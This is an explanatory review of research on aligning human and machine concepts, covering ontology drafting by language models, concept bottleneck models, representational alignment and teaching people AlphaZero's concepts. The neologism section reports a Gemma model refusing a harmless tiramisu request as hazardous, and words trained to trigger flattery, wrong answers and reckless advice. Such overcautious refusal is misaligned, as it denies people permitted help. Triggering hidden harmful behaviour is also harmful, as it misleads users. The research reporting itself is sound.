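Building an ontology by hand takes experts a long time, but language models can now do part of the work. The survey *LLM-empowered knowledge graph construction* (2025) describes semi-automated pipelines in which models turn competency questions into formal OWL definitions and experts step in only at critical checkpoints.

How much work remains for the experts depends on what the models get wrong. In *CQ4OE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 118 competency questions from six published ontologies, on subjects ranging from wine to software. The models recovered the terms named in the questions more reliably than they modelled properties, arranged classes in hierarchies or wrote axioms, which are the formal rules. One of the questions, "Which plants eat animals?", contains the terms "plant", "animal" and "eats". To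 build a usable ontology, a model must also add a class of carnivorous plants, which the question doesn't name, and axioms stating that its members are plants and that they eat animals.

This pattern of errors is a problem for human-machine teams because consistency checking depends on the axioms. In the example of the base, a language model might draft an ontology that includes the terms "restricted area" and "surveillance area" but omits the rule that no place can be both. An officer could then list the village under both, and the reasoner would find no contradiction. The draft would look complete to anyone who checked only the vocabulary.

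Building an ontology therefore still takes a lot of expert time. The way the benchmark was built gives some idea of the care involved. Li and colleagues started with 255 published questions and discarded 145 because the ontology couldn't answer them, they required outside knowledge, or they concerned individual things instead of general classes. Three people then had to agree on every remaining item. They accepted the first annotator's work on 101 of the final 118 questions and revised the other 17, 10 of them from the largest and most complex ontology. None of the six ontologies is about robots or teamwork, so these results are only indirect evidence of how well a model would draft one for a drone team.

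Language models can also write code that serves as an anchor. In *Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), an untrained operator describes and demonstrates hand gestures, and describes how a robot swarm should respond to each. A language model then writes the program that connects the gestures to the responses. In tests, human operators controlled 50 simulated robots, and an operator could change the interface while the swarm was running. This could make anchors much less work to produce. The generated code would still need the same tests as a developer's, since a language model could just as easily give village cells a cost of 5.

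A formal language can still have a role when operators give orders in plain English. Krishnan and Ting (2026) describe drones whose operators state goals in natural language and refer to things in the video feed. A model then translates the operator's intent into a structured plan or code, so a formal layer remains, but the operator doesn't have to write it. *An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its structured framework for commanding drone swarms with a language model succeeded 94% of the time, about as often as expert manual control, while baselines that used a language model directly succeeded 11% of the time. This gives some support to putting an explicit structure between an operator's words and the drones' actions, although the comparison tests the whole framework and can't isolate how much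 of the gain comes from having a formal vocabulary.

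## The case for training machines on human concepts

A semantic anchor has to connect a human word to a machine that was built without that word. Engineers can avoid some of this work by changing what the machine learns. If they train a drone's network so that "village" is one of the quantities it computes in reaching a decision, the commander's word already corresponds to something in the network.

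The stronger reason to train machines on human concepts is that it should make their mistakes easier to foresee. A drone whose network doesn't distinguish villages from industrial estates may follow orders correctly for months and then fail somewhere no commander expected trouble. A network that groups places roughly as people do will still make mistakes, but more of them should be ones a person would expect, such as taking a large farm for a village. The machine's own distinctions are also easier to translate faithfully if they follow the labels people use.

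### Concepts before values

Most discussion of AI alignment is about values. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that before people and AI systems can align their values, they must align the concepts they use to understand the world. A drone can hardly give weight to villagers' safety if nothing in its model of the world corresponds to a villager.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group, makes the argument mathematically. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody act and infers what rewards that person is pursuing. In the paper's example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. But the bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building she doesn't know is unlocked, so she goes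 to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows every route will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

The standard method infers a reward function R from an observed path ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

It calculates P(ζ | R) as if the person planned with the true map T of which actions lead where. Rane and colleagues also infer the simplified map T̃ that the person actually planned with, which is a construal in Ho's sense:

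P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

Some illustrative numbers show the difference. Suppose Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and there is an even chance that she knows about the unlocked building. If she preferred the bakery, she would still go to the fast food restaurant half the time, out of ignorance. If she preferred the restaurant, she would always go there. After seeing her go to the restaurant, an observer who allows for ignorance calculates

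P(prefers bakery) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3,

whereas an observer who takes her knowledge for granted gets zero.

The researchers simulated the problem with mazes containing easily overlooked shortcuts. One simulated walker preferred a pink goal but ignored the shortcuts, so it could reach that goal in only one maze out of three. The program that inferred only rewards wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that the walker preferred the yellow goal. The program that inferred both rewards and construals correctly identified the preference for pink. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 also identified this walker's preference correctly, and 98 or 99 were right about each of the three easier walkers.

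Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the machine can perform if it ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

Here R_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount rate, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 9,900 at γ = 0.99, which suits longer tasks. A small error about what somebody knows can therefore greatly reduce the total reward in a long task, although the formula gives the worst case.

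The researchers hard-coded the two possible construals and acknowledge that this would be insufficient in the real world, where a person might overlook countless features. The experiment also supports a weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The successful program kept the true map of the maze and added a model of the walker's simpler one. It had to identify which concepts the walker was using, but it didn't have to plan with them. A machine whose own concepts were alien to us could pass the same test if it had a good model of its users.

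### Concept bottleneck models

The most direct way to make a network use human concepts is to make it base its decisions only on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older way of doing this. The first part of the network takes an input, such as an x-ray, and estimates a list of named concepts, such as "bone spur". The second part computes the decision from those estimates alone. For training, people have to label each example with the correct concepts as well as the correct decision.

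Consider a made-up model that diagnoses a joint disease from two concepts. Let a be its estimate that the joint space is narrow and b its estimate that there is a bone spur, both between 0 and 1. The second part of the model computes

score = 2a + b − 1.5,

and a positive score means disease. For one patient the model estimates a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, which gives 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.2, so it reports no disease. A doctor looks at the x-ray, sees that the joint space is clearly narrow and changes a to 1. The score becomes 2 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.4, and the decision flips.

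The doctor can also tell before any patient arrives that this model will never diagnose the disease from a bone spur alone, because the score is at most −0.5 when a = 0. If that rule is medically wrong, the doctor already knows which patients the model will misdiagnose.

Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models, which first predict human concepts and then use them to predict the answer. They used 36,369 knee x-rays with ten clinical concepts, and photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were as accurate as an ordinary network, with a typical error of about 0.42 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.44. They were less accurate on the birds. The ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, a bottleneck model with both parts trained together 19.9%, and one with the parts trained separately 24%.

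The bottleneck helped when the researchers changed the backgrounds. They pasted each species onto its own kind of scenery for training and then shuffled the scenery for the test. The ordinary network had come to rely on the scenery and got 63% wrong, while the best bottleneck models got 48% wrong. Many species share an attribute like "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, which made the scenery less useful for predicting it.

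Correcting just two concepts to their true values also reduced the x-ray error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. But a program made these corrections by looking up the true values, and Koh and colleagues wrote that it would take studies with people to show a benefit to a radiologist. In one x-ray model, whose training had put too little weight on getting the concepts right, supplying the true concepts slightly increased the error.

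When a team member changes a symbol in the bottleneck, the decision changes too, which the symbolic interface of Kambhampati and colleagues did not guarantee. The team still can't give orders this way, because a correction like the doctor's only states a fact. Somebody has to add a prohibition such as "do not fly above the village" as a rule, in addition to the concept.

### Concept leakage

A concept estimate can carry more than its name suggests. Suppose that swelling is also a sign of the disease in the made-up example, but nobody put it on the list of concepts. During training, the network can improve its diagnoses by raising a slightly whenever the x-ray shows swelling. Take two patients who both have a normal joint space and b = 0.9. The patient without swelling gets a = 0.1 and the patient with swelling gets a = 0.4. Both estimates are below 0.5, so both count as "not narrow", and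 both are correct. The decisions nevertheless differ:

2 × 0.1 + 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.4 (no disease)

2 × 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.5 = 0.2 (disease)

The second diagnosis may well be right, but the doctor can't tell that it depends on swelling. Worse, if the doctor notices the uncertain 0.4, checks the x-ray and correctly sets a to 0, the score falls to −0.6 and the model misses the disease.

Researchers call this concept leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as surplus accuracy, or how far a model outperforms the best possible predictor that has only the true concepts. In the example, the true concepts are the same for both patients, so no rule based only on those concepts could tell them apart. Another measure compares how much information the estimated and the true concept each carry about the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports this for four kinds of model,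 along with how much extra information the estimates carry about one another. An ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 for leakage about the decision, and a variant called ProbCBM scored highest, at 0.108. A third type, ECBM, scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't show that the decision depends on the concepts.

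The simplest remedy is to round every estimate to 0 or 1 before computing the decision, as in the "hard" bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Both patients would then get a = 0, and the swelling could no longer affect the result. But the model would miss the second patient every time. More elaborate designs are meant to prevent the leak without losing accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a design that showed no leakage in two tests. One test shuffles the concepts, and a model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing. An older "label-free" model, which doesn't need people to label the concepts, leaked strongly.

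Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against removing leakage because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model confined to them will be inaccurate. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck model was right 48% of the time. Adding 500 units with no assigned meaning raised this to 73%. The model was trained to be accurate even after someone had replaced all its concept estimates with the true values, which stops it from storing useful information where a correction would erase it. The leaky model recognised the 22 concepts about as well as the strict one. It also used them similarly, since an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs for each species were the same in both models, compared with 4.5 for two strict models trained from different random starting points.

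Espinosa Zarlenga calls such leakage benign and doubts that it makes a model less interpretable, since an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain a model's predictions anyway. But a user of the strict model can recompute every decision, right or wrong, from the listed concepts, which is impossible when 500 unnamed units are also involved. The choice between the two models depends on whether a team needs more correct answers or a machine whose answers it can predict.

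Correcting only some of a leaky model's concepts can also increase its error. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage while corrections still do arbitrarily large harm. They also observe that busy people correct only a few concepts. To test the effect of partial correction, they trained bird models with 50 concepts each and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the models performed better after all 50 corrections than with none. But in 91.2% of the sequences, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

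Verghese and colleagues then added a training penalty for any single correction that makes the prediction worse. This reduced the share of harmful sequences to 51.4% and the average worst harm by 92.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The remaining harm is small, but a user who corrects two concepts out of fifty still has no guarantee that the prediction will improve.

### Tests with people

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the recent user studies, with 705 participants. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, and others classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items with one of four kinds of support from a model that was right on eight of them.

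| Support | Correct, emails | Correct, sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts the user can change | 83% | 83% |

Across all participants, the concepts did not significantly improve on the model's answer alone in either task. But when the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for those who saw only its answer. With the sparrows, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The others were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer (79%). People who change concepts may simply be more careful, although Bogani and colleagues note that excluding participants who never changed a concept made no such difference with the emails.

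How well people correct concepts probably depends on the kind of concept. Anyone can check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but whether an email conveys "time pressure" is a matter of opinion. Participants changed 33% of the wrong sparrow concepts and only 5% of the right ones, compared with 22% and 9% for the email concepts.

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found less benefit from correcting a model's concepts. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology used a model to diagnose skin conditions. Those who corrected its concepts were right 78.6% of the time, and those who didn't were right 78.0% of the time. In a second experiment, 104 people played blackjack with a model's advice. Players who changed the model's concepts agreed with it more often but did not play significantly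 better, and some trusted it too much. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Measuring representational alignment

Bottleneck models need a list of concepts and human labels for them. Another approach needs no list and compares how a person and a network arrange a whole domain. It measures their representational alignment, the degree to which two systems treat the same things as similar or different. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to measure it in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning.

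A common test is the odd-one-out task. People see three pictures, say a lizard, a dog and a leaf, and choose the one that doesn't belong. Choosing the leaf implies that the lizard and the dog are the most similar pair. A vision network represents each picture as a list of numbers, so researchers can use those lists to calculate how similar each pair is and treat the picture outside the closest pair as the network's choice. They count how often this matches the human choice. Random guessing would match a third of the time.

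Researchers can also compare all the similarities at once. They make one table, called a similarity matrix, of how similar every pair is for people and another for the network, then calculate how well the two correlate. Here is an invented example with four pictures, where rank 1 is the most similar pair.

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard and dog | 1 | 4 |
| Leaf and apple | 2 | 2 |
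| Lizard and leaf | 3 | 1 |
| Dog and apple | 4 | 6 |
| Dog and leaf | 5 | 5 |
| Lizard and apple | 6 | 3 |

The differences in rank are 3, 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3, and their squares add up to 26. Spearman's rank correlation for n pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 26) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.26.

A value of 1 would mean the two orders were identical, and 0 that they were unrelated. This network's main fault is grouping the lizard with green things instead of animals.

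The measure doesn't depend on how either system stores its concepts, so it can compare a brain with a network. For the same reason, it doesn't provide a semantic anchor. Even a network with a correlation of 1 might have no single variable that means "animal".

### Aligning vision models with people

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found a fault in vision models and then corrected it. The models captured similarities between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, fairly well. They were much worse at broad relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals despite looking different. One standard model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds.

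Retraining a large model directly on human judgements would take far more judgements than anybody has collected, so the researchers first built a teacher. They started with an existing vision model and a set of human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. As Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) explain in the preprint of the study, they left the model itself alone and learned a transformation of its output,

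x′ = Wx + b,

where x is the model's list of numbers for a picture, and W and b are the quantities to learn. They chose W and b so that similarities between the transformed lists would reproduce people's choices, including how uncertain people were about each one. A penalty on W kept the transformation from disturbing the fine distinctions the model already made. The teacher matched 61.7% of human choices on new triplets, where the researchers put the ceiling at 66.7% because people disagree among themselves.

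The researchers then transferred this to other models. They ran the teacher on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and sorted the pictures into clusters. They drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another, and the teacher estimated how likely each pair was to be the most similar. This gave them as many simulated human judgements as they wanted. Finally, they trained several student models to give the same probabilities, with another penalty for moving too far from their original settings.

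To test the students, the researchers collected a new dataset, called Levels, from 473 people. Some of its triplets span broad categories, some require subtle distinctions within one category, and some test where one category ends and another begins. The table shows how often the models' choices matched the majority of people. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

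| Kind of triplet | Models before | Models after | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest gains were at the broad level, as the researchers had predicted. Within categories, the weaker models caught up, but the top score, from DINOv1, stayed at 62.9%. Where the models scored higher than a person, they predicted the majority's choice better than a typical individual does. This is useful, but it doesn't mean they understand the categories better than people do.

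The students' uncertainty also became more like people's. On broad triplets, the original models' uncertainty barely correlated with how long people took to answer (−0.01 to 0.18). After training, the correlations were about 0.5. For a team, this may matter more than the accuracy, because a commander can better guess when to double-check a machine that is unsure about the same cases as people.

The training also improved performance on ordinary machine learning tasks. When the models had to classify new pictures after seeing one labelled example of each class, performance improved in 32 of 40 comparisons, and one model did 2.7 times as well at recognising breeds of pets. The models also did better when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, and gained up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. These gains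 are good evidence that human structure is not always a handicap.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on Levels. Both did about as well as or slightly better than the better vision models before alignment, but clearly worse than the aligned ones. Google has since replaced both, so these scores don't show how current models would do.

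### How human-like language models' concepts are

Language models learn from human writing, so they might acquire human concepts without special training. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues tested this in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025), using 77 open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They asked each model 35,000 questions about 128 everyday objects, such as whether a lion is more similar to a banjo or a car, and used the answers to build a map of the objects. They then rotated, scaled and shifted each model's map to fit a map based on 4.7 million human judgements as closely as possible, and measured how much of the human arrangement the model's map explained.

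Models fine-tuned to follow instructions matched people significantly better than models without this training, while size mattered surprisingly little. Scores on standard benchmarks did not reliably predict alignment, though some benchmarks tracked it better than others. A team that wants a model with human-like concepts would therefore have to test for them rather than just pick the most capable model. The largest model in the study had 42 billion parameters, and none of the leading closed models were included, so the findings may not extend to the strongest systems of late 2026.

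### What human concepts leave out

None of these similarity tests had a person and a machine do a job together. A network can group a lizard with a dog, as people do, and still be a poor partner for a commander. Similarity also depends on the task. A barn and a wood have little in common, but they are alike to somebody looking for places where a vehicle could be hidden. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that their models do not account for context. Ho's experiments suggest that people's picture of a situation changes with what they are planning, so a fixed arrangement of concepts can match it only on average.

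People also differ from one another. On the broad triplets in Levels, an individual disagreed with the majority 38% of the time. Training on majority choices gives the machine the concepts of a typical participant, which may not match those of the commander or the technician who services the drone. The preprint adds that representations may vary between cultures and that human judgement has flaws that a machine should ideally not copy.

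The most serious objection is that training a machine on human concepts may remove what makes it useful. The survey of representational alignment cites work in which better object recognition models often matched human judgements less well. It also reports that models very close to people and models very far from them both learned better from a few examples than those in between. Making a machine somewhat more like people could therefore make it perform worse.

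Espinosa Zarlenga's strict bird model, which had only the 22 human concepts, was 25 percentage points less accurate than the one that could use anything in the picture. Some of the lost information was surely ordinary, such as attributes that birdwatchers know but that were missing from the list, and longer lists would recover it. But some of the information useful to a network may have no human name, and a machine confined to human concepts could never use it or pass it on.

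## The case for teaching people the machine's concepts

A machine confined to human concepts may lose the distinctions that let it outperform people. Describing a machine's own concepts in human vocabulary could also mislead its teammates about what it is doing. Some researchers conclude that people should learn the machine's concepts.

The standard example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suggest that AlphaGo recognised a general pattern on the board that people hadn't thought of and still haven't identified. They expect such cases to become more common as machines overtake people at more tasks.

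### The argument for new words

Hewitt and colleagues treat understanding and controlling AI as a single communication problem. People and machines have different but overlapping sets of concepts. Researchers mostly look for human concepts inside machines, so they can find only the concepts both share. To learn the machine's other concepts, people need new words (neologisms), just as chess players needed "fork" and "pin" to discuss games without describing every position in full.

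New words should also make people more careful where human and machine concepts overlap. Researchers once found a unit in a neural network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to everything people would call sentiment and to nothing else. Hewitt and colleagues would write sentiment_M, as a reminder that the machine's concept only resembles the human one. Similarly, if the surveillance drone's network responds to vehicles that stop near the fence, and the display labels this "hostile", the commander won't expect an alarm about a delivery van. An unfamiliar label would at least prompt the commander to ask what it covers.

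New words face the same trade-off between too much detail and too little as Rosch's basic-level names. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be used, while "thing" is too general to be informative. Hewitt and colleagues see the same problem in descriptions of machines. A full record of a network's calculations is exact but doesn't help a person, and "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is too vague to help anyone control a machine. They add that the concept must be within the learner's reach, a condition they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

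Hewitt and colleagues dispute the objection that the gap will close by itself as larger models get better at human language. They argue that this trend applies only until machines reach human level, and that superhuman machines will probably widen the gap. They largely accept a second objection, that existing words are enough if the description is long enough, but ask the reader to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of saying "house", which would also prevent people from forming words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

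The argument depends on the premise that the two sets of concepts differ, which the authors assume. Chess offers some evidence on both sides. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, could read many human chess concepts from its network. The overlap can therefore be large even without human training data. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which matter more for its strength. This drop fits the premise but doesn't show whether the deeper layers contain anything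 a person could learn.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The most direct test is to find such a concept and teach it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with four current or former world chess champions in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the activity of one of the network's layers. To find a direction, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in some position with a line that its search had rated lower. Let z⁺_t be the layer's activity after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻_t its activity after t moves of the other. They looked for a vector v, with one number for each unit in the layer,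 that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t for every t up to T,

where T is the length of the line and ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of the numbers in v. The constraint requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the other at every step. Minimising the sum sets most of the numbers to zero, so that the concept involves as few units as possible. (A vector of nothing but zeros would meet the constraint as written, so a solver also needs some further condition, such as a minimum difference between the two scores.)

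In a made-up layer with three units, suppose the activity after one move is (0.9, 0.4, 0.2) on the preferred line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.6) on the other. The vector (1, 0, 0) passes because 0.9 is more than 0.3, and (0, 0, 1) fails because 0.2 is less than 0.6. The real constraints cover many moves and several inferior lines that branch off at different points, so far fewer vectors pass. If a plan aims to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

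This procedure does not show the researchers what a vector means, but they can search for other positions in which the same vector separates AlphaZero's choice from a worse one. They called these positions prototypes and used them for all the teaching.

Most of the vectors were of no use, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether they could teach a concept to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero from partway through its training. The student chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. The researchers trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

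The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues ran grandmaster games and AlphaZero's own games through the network and counted the independent directions in the resulting activity. In layer 19, they found 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, which suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something extra. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than directions from human games. That removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 18 of every 1,000 original candidates survived. "Novel" here means poorly represented in the records of human play, so a grandmaster might still understand a concept that passed this filter.

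Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each concept. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. They first tried the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
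| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated to e3. The seemingly pointless detour drew the pawn forward, which exposed the black king and made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. Without the pawn's advance, White would have been lost. On this concept, the grandmaster went from none of four puzzles to two of four.

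The improvement is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. Scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. With results this mixed, an ordinary standard error across the concepts would be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report. They describe the study as a proof of concept and call for a larger one.

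They also describe no control group for the grandmasters. They compared the student network with a network trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied ordinary AlphaZero games and then took the same test. The players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but reply that top players already look for non-obvious ideas and so have less to gain from the hint. That is plausible for a world champion, but confirming it would require a control group.

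It is also unclear whether the players learned AlphaZero's concept or a rule of their own that often leads to the same move. The researchers found it hard to say what united the positions in a set. They taught with puzzles instead of new words, so the players learned no term for the concept that they could use with each other or with a machine.

### New words for language models

Language models let researchers try out new words directly. A model receives each word as an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. In neologism learning, researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary, put it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust the word's embedding until the model's responses resemble a set of examples. The rest of the model stays fixed, so its behaviour changes only when somebody uses the word.

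In one of the preliminary trials in their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score its own responses and trained a word, good_M, on the difference between the best and the worst. Asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, saying the ingredients might be hazardous. Refusals were often the responses it scored lowest, so people could learn something about the model's standards from the word. The effect was modest, though. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 to responses requested as "extremely good_M" and 3.2 to those requested as the opposite, on a scale where it usually gave 4 out of 5.

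A fuller test came from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, using Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model. They trained words for seven kinds of response, such as flattery and wrong answers, on 2,100 examples each. They then asked the model what each word meant. To check the answer, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The score is the share of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples that the prompt closes:

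score = (result − normal) / (training examples − normal)

One word stood for single-sentence answers. Gemma's answers normally averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples averaged 1.2. Gemma listed "lack" as one of the word's synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average fell to 15.8 sentences, which closed 65% of the gap between Gemma's normal length and that of the training examples. The same request reduced the median answer from a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would take "lack" as a request for brevity. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

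| Kind of response | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The descriptions, each a paragraph of ordinary English, did nearly as well as the words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn what a word means, and it also supports the objection that existing vocabulary is enough. The single synonyms did badly, so the advantage of a new word is that it is compact.

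But a high score doesn't guarantee that a description is right. The description for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, avoid complete sentences and make spelling mistakes. This closed 127% of the gap, because gibberish is certainly wrong. But a reader would expect the word to produce gibberish, when researchers had trained it on incorrect answers. Gemini-2.5-Flash also wrote the descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so they weren't entirely Gemma's own work.

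Most of these concepts were already human ones. The closest to an alien concept was that of a response that a Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with a new word for the concept and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. When asked for responses that were short, full of numbers and probable at once, it scored 0.48 with three new words and 0.39 with examples. Examples worked better for short responses alone, at 92% compared with 74% for the new word.

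Newer tests on larger models are less favourable to the descriptions. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) used new words to confine harmful behaviour to a word that users can't type, but they also tested how Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B explained the words. They trained one word on reckless advice about extreme sports and collected 90 one-word explanations of it from each model. Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", with "risky", "careless" and "negligence" further down the list. Gemma's most common answers were "understand" and "lied", and OLMo's were "entity" and "object". All three models could still reliably judge whether a piece of advice had the trait that the word stood for. A model can thus apply a word correctly without being able to explain it, much as the grandmasters could find moves from a concept that nobody could define.

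One-word answers are a harsher test than a questionnaire, and single synonyms also did badly in the 2025 study. The training method matters too. In a pilot with smaller Qwen models, Africa and Holmes trained words only through requests like "Give me a ___ answer", as in the 2025 study. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, concept and training method, the model failed a test of recognising and comparing examples of the concept. Adding questions such as "Does this contain ___?" to the training fixed this in nearly every case. Plain English also remained more effective than the new word at producing the behaviour. Before any further training, an English instruction multiplied the odds of a reckless answer over a safe one by more than 50, while the new word alone multiplied them by two to five on Qwen and did not raise them on Gemma.

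In none of these experiments did people have to learn a new word and use it in their own work.

### What happens outside games

In one such case from cancer research, Wulczyn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict patients' survival from images of their tissue. As *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer* (2026) recounts, the researchers then grouped small patches of the images by how the network represented them. The group most strongly linked to high predicted risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. No pathologist had specified this pattern in advance. The researchers named it the tumor-adipose feature.

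They then asked five people whether each of 200 patches contained it. Two specialist pathologists were right 87% and 90.5% of the time, and three people without that specialty were right 90%, 93% and 95.5% of the time. This is better evidence than the chess study that people can learn a machine's category, because the participants had to identify the category itself. It also suggests that learners don't always have to be the best in the world. A pattern visible in a single image is probably much easier to learn than a plan that unfolds over ten moves.

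The case gives less support to the claim that human vocabulary falls short. In the same year, another group reported a feature they called SARIFA, which pathologists had found with an ordinary microscope. It consists of at least five tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers* (2024), the two features are very similar but not identical. The network was a useful prompt to look in the right place, but people had reached almost the same concept without it and could define it in words they already had.

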